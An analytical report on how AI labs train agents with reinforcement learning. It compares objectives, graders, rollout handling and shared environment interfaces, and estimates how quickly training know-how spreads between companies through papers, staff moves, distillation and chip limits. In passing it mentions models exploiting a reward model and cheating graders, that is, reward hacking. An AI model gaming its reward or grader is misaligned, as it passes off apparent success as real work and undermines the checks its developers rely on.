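Developers also disagree about how to grade work that tests can't check. Z.ai combines rules, a reward model that outputs a score, and language models that act as judges. It keeps the reward model because that model's scores vary little, even though a model in training can exploit it more easily. DeepSeek has abandoned such reward models. Its agent grades attempts against written criteria, and RL trains the agent both to do the work and to grade it.

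The labs also differ in how they handle long rollouts, which matter most for agents. DeepSeek's cluster can interrupt any job to make room for a more urgent one. If the chance of interruption is 1 per cent a minute, a ten-minute rollout finishes without interruption 90 per cent of the time, but a 100-minute one only 37 per cent. Restarting interrupted rollouts from scratch would skew the training data towards short ones and teach the model to be brief. DeepSeek prevents this by saving each token as the model writes it. Z.ai drops rollouts that began too many model versions ago, which probably also favours short rollouts, because long ones are more likely to span many versions.

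### Does swapping one component change little?

*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained small Qwen models to answer questions about long documents, changing only the RL objective between runs. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 26.6 after imitation, and RL raised this to 36.2 with DAPO, 35.4 with GSPO and 35.0 with CISPO. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 25.7 to 35.4, 33.9 and 34.0 respectively. RL added 8 to 10 points with each objective, while the choice of objective changed the score by about 1.5 points at most. The test has 503 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points, which is too large to rank the three methods reliably.

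Changing the grader had about three times the effect of changing the objective. LongR's grader also rewards the model for quoting passages that are relevant to the question. A separate model measures relevance by how much easier the passage is to predict given the question and the document. With DAPO used throughout, adding this reward raised the scores by 3.4 and 5.0 points. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* is consistent with this, since Cursor's main advice is to scale up training and keep it close to the agent's real work.

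Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *APPO*, found a similar pattern with agents that use tools. They compared five general-purpose objectives on ten tests of maths and knowledge. Average scores ranged from 50.4 to 51.5 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 54.8 to 58.0 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their own method scored 57.4 and 62.2. It finds points in a rollout where the model was uncertain and the choice seems to have affected what followed, then generates new continuations from there. The results suggest that how an agent collects and learns from rollouts can matter more than which general objective it uses. The size of the gain is less certain, because researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

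The objectives differed much more in Tang and colleagues' experiments. They compared GRPO, DAPO, CISPO and GSPO on a 104-billion-parameter model, because repeating the test on the trillion-parameter one would have taken too much computing. CISPO improved fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO, and the risk of instability followed the same order. CISPO and DAPO give unlikely words more influence, which also magnifies small numerical differences between the generating and training software. With GSPO, the variety of the model's answers didn't collapse, but the answers hardly grew longer, so GSPO did little to teach a pretrained model to reason.

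Run length probably explains much of the conflict with LongR. Yu and colleagues trained for 200 updates. With Tang and colleagues' usual set-up, training collapsed within roughly 800 steps. Adding IcePop, a filter that Z.ai also used for GLM-5, delayed the collapse until about step 2,700. Tang and colleagues finally prevented the collapse by dividing the training software's probability for each token by the generating software's, so that the ratio included the mismatch between them. A firm that compared these set-ups over 200 updates might have concluded that they were equally good.

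A component can be sufficient in one recipe and fail in another, so IcePop's failure doesn't mean that Z.ai was wrong to use it. Z.ai's reasoning stage updated the model only on fresh attempts, while Tang and colleagues took up to 16 updates from each batch, which gave the two sets of probabilities more chance to drift apart.

Plain GRPO failed much sooner in *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026). A 3-billion-parameter agent had up to three turns to choose documents, read them and answer a question. After 50 updates it scored 0.430 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer, up from 0.252 before training. By update 150 every output broke the required format, and the score was zero. All attempts then received the same penalty, so GRPO had nothing to compare and the model couldn't recover. To prevent this, Dou added a reward for each document in proportion to how much it raised the probability that a frozen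 copy of the model gave to the correct answer. With these rewards, the agent reached 0.518.

This is weak evidence against the common recipe, because Dou had only two small graphics cards and used two attempts per question. If 90 per cent of outputs break the format, both attempts fail 81 per cent of the time. With 16 attempts, all would fail only 19 per cent of the time, so the model would have had far more chances to recover. The experiment also skipped the imitation stage that usually teaches an agent the format, and the model broke the format in 59 per cent of its outputs before RL began. But the experiment does show what can happen to a firm that treats GRPO alone as the standard recipe.

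The choice also matters when rollouts are old. In *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned from rollouts that were 128 updates old. It solved 35 per cent of problems on the first try with plain GRPO, and 55 and 59 per cent with two methods that correct for age. The method that scored 59 per cent did slightly worse than the other on a 4-billion-parameter model, so neither correction is clearly better. A firm can avoid most of the problem by using fresher rollouts.

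Any of the popular objectives will probably do for a short run on a small model. They are not interchangeable in long runs, because the objective, the penalty and the corrections for mismatched software depend on one another.

### Do settings carry over to new models and tasks?

Settings seem to carry over well within a company. DeepSeek trained V4's specialists with GRPO settings close to those in its earlier work, even though its largest model had grown from 671 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters and used a new design. NVIDIA also trained Nemotron 3 Ultra largely with a procedure from its earlier models.

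Some settings are also similar across companies. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was one millionth for Dou's 3-billion-parameter model, LongR's models, and the research agents trained in *QUEST* (2026). It was only twice as high for Ant Group's trillion-parameter model. Agreement across such a range of sizes is striking, but some of it may be habit. QUEST and LongR used the same training program, verl, and researchers often keep a setting that works without testing others.

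Other settings vary much more. Z.ai used 32 attempts per task for reasoning, NVIDIA and Ant Group used 16, and QUEST used eight. JetBrains allowed rollouts to be up to two updates old, while SemiAnalysis allowed up to 16 in two of its test runs. GSPO's published limits were about ten times too tight for the Meta-led ScaleRL study. A newcomer can start with the common learning rate but has to work out most of the other settings itself.

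A new model design can also break a recipe that used to work. GLM-5 uses a form of attention in which the model picks out the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens each time it writes a new one. Some fast versions of the selection function can pick different tokens when given the same input, so the generating and training software could base their probabilities on different parts of the same text. With these functions, performance dropped sharply after only a few RL steps, a problem that a firm could not have predicted from GRPO's formula. Z.ai solved it by switching to a slightly slower function that always gives the same result, and by freezing the part of the model that ranks the tokens.

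Moving a recipe to a new type of task is harder still. Z.ai trained GLM-5 on maths, science, coding and tool-use questions in one stage with the same objective, and found steady gains in each. But it changed the objective for long agent tasks. In asynchronous training, several versions of the model may write parts of one rollout, and calculating the usual ratio exactly would require storing all of them. Z.ai instead uses the probabilities that the generating software recorded when it produced each token, and ignores any token whose probability has since moved too far in either direction. Since Z.ai had to change its own recipe for agents, other firms have little reason to expect settings from maths papers to work unchanged on theirs.

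### Do firms share software and interfaces?

In October 2026 OpenEnv, an open project for connecting training programs to environments, announced that it was joining the Agentic AI Foundation, which maintains shared standards for agents. According to the maintainers' *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), a training program uses the same three commands for a word game as for a calendar: one to start a task, one to submit an action and one to check the current state. After each action, the program receives what the agent can now see, a score, and whether the task has ended.

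A neutral foundation should make companies more willing to rely on the interface, because no competitor controls it. But the interface standardises the easier part, and whoever builds each environment still decides what the agent can see, what it can do and how to score it. OpenEnv's maintainers cite a set of calendar tasks in which agents succeeded about 90 per cent of the time when the instructions identified each calendar by its code, and about 40 per cent when they described it in ordinary language. Both versions could use the same commands, but the first might be too easy to teach a model much, while the second might be well suited to training.

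Shared practices may help as much as shared commands. In one OpenEnv project, an agent learned to paint with code, but it received a score of zero whenever the software that displayed the picture timed out, so the model was penalized for a computer failure. The developer then excluded those attempts from the comparison. Z.ai does the same when a coding environment crashes. If more than half of a group's attempts are still valid, it repeats some of them to fill the gaps, and otherwise it drops the whole group. Agreeing on such details is useful because it prevents errors that no training objective can correct.

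OpenEnv's rivals include NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, Prime Intellect's common interface, and Harbor, the format Z.ai uses for its terminal tasks. DeepSeek built a private system that can run hundreds of thousands of environments at once. A fair test would be to take a hundred environments written for one of these systems and count how many run in the others without changes and give the same scores. The test would take few resources, and a result above 90 would be strong evidence of a shared standard.

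The software that controls training is no more uniform. Z.ai uses slime, NVIDIA uses NeMo RL, Ant Group uses Areal, QUEST and LongR use verl, and DeepSeek uses its own. The lower-level libraries overlap more. NVIDIA and Ant Group both update their models with versions of Megatron, and Z.ai and Ant Group both generate rollouts with SGLang. NVIDIA says that its libraries turn post-training "from bespoke research code into repeatable infrastructure". This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it fits the lower-level libraries better than the whole system.

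Two systems that share an interface for exchanging text could still train badly together, because software can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. If the environment returns finished text and the training program splits it again, the program may reward tokens that the model never chose. In *GLM-5*, Z.ai reports that it found passing on the exact tokens critical.

### Does new work cut costs or replace the method?

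Many recent papers keep GRPO and try to run it faster. *DORA* (2026) presents an asynchronous training system and uses GRPO as its representative method. It describes a limit on the age of rollouts as a standard condition for guaranteeing convergence. *ThunderSync* (2026) aims to speed up RL for agents without losing quality. Such work is typical of an industry with a dominant design, as the improvements to the DC-3 were.

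Other work replaces parts of the method. DeepSeek's V3.2 had a stage of RL on mixed types of task. For V4, DeepSeek replaced that stage with one in which a single student model learned from more than ten specialist models. Anyone who defined the standard recipe at the end of 2025 as imitation followed by RL would have missed a stage that Z.ai, NVIDIA and DeepSeek all used in 2026.

The new stage is only limited evidence against a settled recipe, because it changes how DeepSeek combines skills more than how its models acquire them. DeepSeek still trains every specialist with imitation and GRPO. Stronger evidence would be a leading developer training a top agent without comparing groups of attempts. That may happen soon. *ThunderSync* cites a July 2026 paper on "single-rollout" optimisation for agents by Zhenyu Hou, who also worked on Z.ai's GLM-4.5, and three colleagues. If one attempt per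 task is enough, GRPO's group average, the feature that made it popular, becomes unnecessary. Companies would have a good reason to switch, since generating 16 long attempts at every task is expensive.

Someone could measure the trend by sorting developers' new reports every half-year by whether they keep, modify or replace the previous objective, and doing the same for each training stage. If the recipe has settled, there should be few replacements for several years. The reports from 2026 already include one, so that period would be starting again now.

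### Do results vary less between firms?

Public scores are poor evidence of whether industry has settled on a standard recipe. Tang and colleagues collected results for models from eight developers. On AIME 2026, the scores ranged from 89.8 to 98.3, a gap of 8.5 points. On the February 2026 round of HMMT, a harder maths competition, the same models ranged from 72.7 to 96.7, a gap of 24 points. The AIME gap is smaller partly because no model can score above 100, so it doesn't reliably indicate convergence.

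Differences in final scores also reflect pretraining, model size and how long the model is allowed to think. The same Ant Group research team used essentially the same recipe to train two models. After the first stage of RL, the trillion-parameter model scored 84.2 on AIME 2026 and the 104-billion-parameter model scored 65.3. Two firms with identical recipes could easily end up 19 points apart, so a wide gap between firms isn't proof that their recipes differ.

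The comparison needs a common starting point. The best existing example is the first attempt in the DAPO paper to reproduce DeepSeek's result. It used the same starting model and the same named method but fell 17 points short. That gap measures how much a published recipe left out in early 2025. Nobody seems to have repeated this test for agents with a 2026 model.

One test would be to give ten teams the same open-weight model, tasks, graders and computing budget, and let them choose the rest of the recipe. Each team would train the agent twice, so that the organisers could separate differences between teams from luck. At Will Brown's price of about $50,000 for a large agent run, the 20 runs would cost an affordable $1 million or so in chip time. If average scores varied no more between teams than between one team's two runs, the recipe would be settled for practical purposes, even if the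 teams used different names for their objectives. A gap as large as the one DAPO reported would show that much of the knowledge is still missing from the papers.

### Signs that can mislead

Leading companies may agree less than published reports suggest. Most of the detailed reports come from Chinese developers, NVIDIA and academic groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish very little about their RL objectives, how they handle old rollouts or how they combine specialist models. They could be using the published methods, or they could have replaced them long ago. We can therefore learn more from the reports about what a newcomer can copy than about how companies train the best agents.

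A method can also become more popular because it is already popular. A researcher who downloads verl gets a working version of GRPO, and reviewers expect a comparison with it. The next paper adds to the impression that everyone has chosen GRPO, even if few researchers have seriously compared it with anything else. Experiments that swap one component are better evidence than a count of the papers that use it, provided the experiments run long enough.

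A method can look like the standard and still be replaced quickly, as PPO was by GRPO. Dou notes that PPO and its variants were widely used to train language models on human preferences. In 2023, PPO had common components, shared code and a stream of papers making it easier to run. Within about two years, GRPO had taken its place in most published work on reasoning.

*DORA* classes GRPO as a variant of PPO, with some justification, since GRPO kept PPO's ratio and the limits on it but dropped the second model. In broad terms, the recipe has hardly changed since 2022, although no two companies have ever used exactly the same one. A useful description includes the choices that change the cost or outcome of a run, such as dropping the second model.

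The switch from PPO to GRPO was fairly easy. A company that had built good tasks and graders for PPO could reuse them with GRPO, because both methods only need a score for each attempt. Much of the rollout software carried over as well. Distillation from specialists also needs the teachers' probabilities, but the specialists still learn from scored attempts. A firm deciding what to build now can therefore treat the objective as replaceable and put most of its effort into tasks and graders, which it is likely to need for whichever method comes next.

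## How fast does know-how pass between companies?

Know-how in AI passes between companies within months, which is probably faster than in most industries. Depending on the test, the best open-weight models usually match scores that the leading closed models reached three to ten months earlier. These lags show how fast ability spreads, but they are only a rough guide to how fast know-how does, because a company can also catch up by buying more chips or by training on a rival's outputs without learning the rival's methods.

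For comparison, the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms in 13 industries for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He reported that rivals usually learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how it worked within about a year. They still had to copy it. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner studied 48 new products and found that imitation cost about 65 per cent as much as the original work and took about 70 per cent as long. Unless it used distillation to avoid having to learn how the rival's model worked, an AI company that matches that model in six months has learned and copied the method in about half the time Mansfield's firms needed for the learning alone.

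### How know-how travels

The spread of know-how is easiest to date when it happens through published papers. MiniMax described its CISPO objective in June 2025, and by October the Meta-led ScaleRL study had adopted it. But papers leave things out, as the DAPO researchers found when they tried to reproduce DeepSeek's result. Open weights reveal even less about method, so a company that downloads Kimi K2.5 gets the model's abilities without learning how Moonshot produced them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which included the data recipe required by the usual definition of open source.

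Publication also helps the leaders. Epoch AI points out that the biggest companies follow the academic literature too. If a paper makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power can still do only a tenth as much training.

People who change jobs can bring knowledge that papers omit, such as which ideas failed and how much tuning a method needed. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies like Mistral AI, but many others go where pay is higher. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the gap is still about twofold after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves therefore spread know-how, but they don't clearly favour the companies that are behind.

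Distillation does favour them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. How much of R1's ability a smaller model appears to pick up depends on its size and on the test. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, and distilled models with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters scored 72.6, 55.5 and 28.9. On MATH, an easier set of problems, the smallest model scored 83.9 against R1's 97.3, so MATH alone would suggest that it had learned most of what R1 could do.

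A company that trains on Claude's solutions also doesn't learn which tasks, graders or settings Anthropic used. When Anthropic releases a better model, the company has to collect new outputs. It will probably still need its own RL to build agents that work well in many environments.

Suppliers and customers were an important channel for know-how in some of the industries Mansfield studied, and AI suppliers such as Mercor and Fireworks also serve several customers. If a supplier learns from one lab's complaints how to stop models from cheating a grader, it can sell better graders to the next lab. Nobody seems to have measured how much know-how spreads this way, but some buyers evidently worry about it, because they pay extra for exclusive tasks.

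The last channel is the knowledge that something works, which no company can keep secret once it sells the product. Suppose a new idea has ten possible versions, each of which costs $10 million to test, and there is a 20 per cent chance that exactly one works. A company that tests them in turn until one works or none are left spends $91 million on average. It succeeds one time in five, so each success costs $455 million on average. Once a rival has shown that one version works, the expected cost of finding it falls by $400 million to $55 million, even if the rival reveals nothing else. Learning which version works saves only another $45 million, bringing the cost to $10 million.

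Two real cases fit this pattern. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. R1 may have used only a tenth as much training compute as o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

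### The measured lags

Epoch AI has the longest record of how far followers trail the leading models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. To measure the lag on a given day, its researchers take the best open-weight model and find the last date when the world's best model scored no higher.

Others have measured lags on particular skills or for particular models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, both looked at hacking. When Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the blogger scaling01 (2026) compared it with American models on two indices in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Raschka (2026), in *How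 Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, made a similar comparison for the newest open models in December. Another analysis, from around mid-2026, used nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers aren't supposed to see.

| Comparison | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
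| Chinese models, ECI | Average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3, ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| Open-weight models, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 | AISI |
| Open-weight models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Open-weight models, visual reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
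| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | mid-2026 | 4 to 6 months | 17-benchmark analysis |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | mid-2026 | 8 to 10 months | 17-benchmark analysis |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |

### Why the lags disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. ECI scores are uncertain, so for the 2026 figure Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled data. It counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required the open model's score to be higher outright, the lag would be six months instead of four. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the effect of changing the rule, and four months is within the 2025 estimate's 90 per cent interval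 of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so open models may not have fallen further behind.

The averages also cover different models and years. The Chinese average includes a long early period, ending in May 2024, when no Chinese model could match GPT-4. That period produced the maximum lag of 14 months. The average for open models includes Meta's Llama 3.1, which for a while was about as good as the best closed model. The seven-month average is therefore a better measure of past lags than of how quickly Chinese companies learn now.

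Private benchmarks probably measure real ability better than public ones, because a company that is behind and wants to look competitive has a strong reason to train on tasks like the public ones. The lag on private benchmarks was nearly twice as long as on public ones. This may slightly overstate the true lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose mistakes can lower the scores.

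The lag also depends on the type of task. AISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks, each requiring a specific skill, and it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but well below the strongest closed American models.

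AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. For agents in general, the second explanation would be more worrying for followers. If followers lag furthest on long tasks, ordinary benchmarks will overstate their agents' abilities.

Kimi K3's two lags differ because they depend heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis index, which gives the shorter lag, puts 58 per cent of its weight on agent tasks and short coding problems, and Kimi K3 was very good at these. The ECI, which gives the longer lag, accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and covers more advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The shorter lag may matter more to a firm that wants a coding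 agent, while the longer one is more relevant to a firm that wants help with research.

The difference in what open and closed models can do may grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Mozilla estimated from METR's data that open models trail by about 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete successfully half the time, so closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. The difference is about 50 minutes when the best closed model manages two-hour tasks, and five hours when it manages 12-hour tasks. Fogelson and colleagues prove that cheap models eventually match the leader on ordinary benchmarks, but that on a measure without a maximum, such as task length, a leader whose budget keeps growing can stay ahead forever.

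### Why a lag in ability isn't a lag in know-how

A company that fully understood a rival's new method on the day it was released would still have to train a model, which might take three months, to use Epoch AI's example. Companies also release models in cycles. If a company releases a major model every six months and learns about a method at a random time, its next release is three months away on average. A lag of four months is therefore compatible with know-how that spreads almost at once.

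Similar test scores are also compatible with know-how that spreads slowly. A company that trains its model on a leader's outputs can match the leader's scores on many tests without learning how the leader got them or how to produce the next improvement.

Computing power can also lengthen or shorten the lag. A company with a tenth of the leader's chips may know what to do but have too few chips to do it. More computing power doesn't guarantee a short lag, though. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and has far more computing power than Moonshot, yet Ergo was almost twice as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may know less about training, or it may have aimed for a cheaper model.

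Release dates also distort the measured lag, because companies use their best models before they sell them. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement on 7 April. If that version was the same as the one announced, a lag measured from the announcement date is at least six weeks too short.

A better measure of how fast know-how spreads would be the time between a leader's first use of a method and each rival's first successful use. This can be measured for published methods, such as CISPO, which took four months to reach the ScaleRL study. But outsiders usually don't know either date for the methods that matter most at the leading companies.

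### A simple model of the gap

A follower improves partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. The further behind it is, the more there is to copy. Suppose the leader gains 2 ECI points a month. Each month, the follower gains 1 point from its own research and closes another eighth of the gap by copying.

If the gap is 4 points, the follower gains 1.5 points a month, so the gap widens. If the gap is 16 points, it gains 3 points a month, and the gap shrinks. At 8 points, it gains 1 point from its own research and 1 from copying, exactly as much as the leader, and the gap stays where it is. In general:

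gap = (leader's pace − follower's own pace) / share of the gap closed each month

Here the gap is (2 − 1) / 0.125, or 8 points. Since the leader gains 2 points a month, the follower is 4 months behind. The inputs were chosen so that these figures match the average gap and lag that Epoch AI measured in early 2026.

| Change from the example | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 4 months |
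| Copying closes half as much of the gap each month | 16 points | 8 months |
| The follower's own research slows to 0.5 points a month | 12 points | 6 months |
| The leader speeds up to 4 points a month | 24 points | 6 months |

The bottom row is most relevant if AI speeds up research mainly at the companies that own the best models. In that row, the gap in ability triples but the lag in months grows by only 50%, so people who track only the lag could miss most of the change.

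Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses the same model to calculate how long a country could safely pause AI development while a rival caught up. If the leader in the example stopped completely, the follower would need about 5.5 months to catch up, longer than its lag of 4 months. Copying slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy, and by the end the follower depends almost entirely on its own research. The catch-up time is ln(1 + *u*) divided by the share of the gap that copying closes each month, where *u* is the ratio of copying to own research at the start. With a ratio of 1, this is 0.693 / 0.125, or about 5.5 months.

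Nobody has measured the share of the gap that copying closes. Gan estimates it at 10.6 per cent a month by assuming that the follower is six months behind and would need a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those assumptions, copying provides about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress. In a simplified version of the model, that figure is 94 per cent if the follower is four months behind and 58 per cent if it is eight.

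Measuring the gap can't show how fast know-how passes between companies, because very different followers can have the same gap. A follower would also stay 8 points behind if it gained 1.5 points a month from its own research and copied a sixteenth of the gap each month, or if it did no research and copied a quarter. If copying stopped, the follower in the original example would be 14 points behind after six months, while the stronger researcher would be 11 points behind and the pure copier 20.

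The estimate of 2 points a month for the leader's pace is also too high. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and by October 2026 the best models scored slightly above the 166 that Epoch AI gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The leader therefore gained a little over 1.1 points a month. At that pace, an 8-point gap is a lag of about seven months. This is close to the six months that Epoch AI gets with its stricter rule for ties, so the headline lag of four months is probably too short.

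The gap may never settle. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes cycles in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with an advance, such as reasoning or agents, and then the others work out what it did and close the gap. A model that assumes the gap changes smoothly is still useful for judging which changes matter most, but an average lag measured at the end of one cycle poorly predicts the lag at the start of the next.

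### How much is secret?

If know-how spread instantly, companies with the same computing power would produce equally good models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute, release period and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50 to 69 per cent.

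Companies evidently had advantages that others hadn't copied, since the developer's identity explained 14 to 18 per cent of the differences in scores. DeepSeek's models did as well as small developers' models that used 2.3 times as much compute, and Microsoft's did as well as those that used about 60 times as much. Improvements that spread across the whole field made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period.

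For the very best models, those advantages mattered much less. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of their performance. GPT-4.5, the top model in the last part of the period, used almost 5,000 times as much training compute as Llama 2 70B, the top model in the first part. That increase would have been enough to produce the whole improvement by itself. The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, but Mertens and colleagues reached the same broad conclusion without such estimates.

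Efficiency mattered far more for models below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to the fall. NVIDIA made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller model on the larger one's outputs. The study seems to count only the compute used in that last step, so the 50-fold figure probably overstates the gain. A company without the larger model would have needed far more compute to get the same result.

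Microsoft's advantage may have a similar explanation, since its small Phi models learned from a lot of text written by other models. Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of secret sauce, so some of what they measured is ability that one model passed to another rather than secret know-how.

Efficiency also varied greatly within companies. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one from the same company at the 10th percentile. Some of those models were built for special purposes, so a general test understates their abilities, and some were probably failed experiments. Either way, hiring a company's engineers would not have given a rival a method that worked every time.

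These percentages are not a reliable guide to today's agents, because the data end in March 2025, leave out reasoning models, and mostly reflect pretraining. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, including o1, progress at the frontier depended less on scale, so know-how may matter more for RL. The study also treats each company's advantage as constant, so it can show that secrets existed but not how long they lasted.

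### What slows the spread

Leading companies publish little about RL, and they can also keep their best models away from rivals, who then can't use the outputs to train their own. Anthropic, for instance, launched Mythos Preview through a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. It is harder to hide the fact that something works, because a company that wants customers has to show what its model can do.

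Followers benefit from open weights only while somebody keeps releasing them. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba is moving towards closed models, and Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model less than two years after Mark Zuckerberg published an essay calling open source the way forward. But Baidu opened ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1, and Amazon released Ergo's weights in December 2026. If one company closes its models, the harm to followers is limited as long as another good open model is available. On Raschka's figures, removing Kimi K3.1 Pro would have lengthened the lag from 93 days to 177 at most.

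Restrictions on chips and distillation could do more to slow the spread of know-how. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American rules on overseas data centres and OpenAI and Anthropic's tighter blocks on distillation are delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as attacks on tactics that Chinese developers have long relied on. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

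The model gives a rough idea of the possible effect. If releases come half as often but each brings the same improvement as before, the follower's own pace halves, from 1 point a month to 0.5. If the blocks on distillation also halve the share of the gap that copying closes, the gap would slowly grow toward 24 points, or a lag of 12 months. After a year it would be about 16 points, or 8 months, so a lag that barely changes in the first few months of 2027 wouldn't prove that the restrictions had failed.

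The restrictions may also work less well than this. A chip shortage makes distillation more attractive, because distillation can replace some of a company's own RL. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. This is hard to block for a company that sells its models' outputs, because a rival collecting training data can look much like a large customer generating code.

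Restrictions on chips and distillation arrived together, so a longer Chinese lag wouldn't show which one caused it. American developers of open models are a useful comparison because they face only the distillation blocks. If they keep up while Chinese companies fall behind, chips were probably the bigger constraint. If both groups fall behind, followers were relying more on the leaders' outputs than on published methods, and know-how was spreading more slowly than the short lags suggested.
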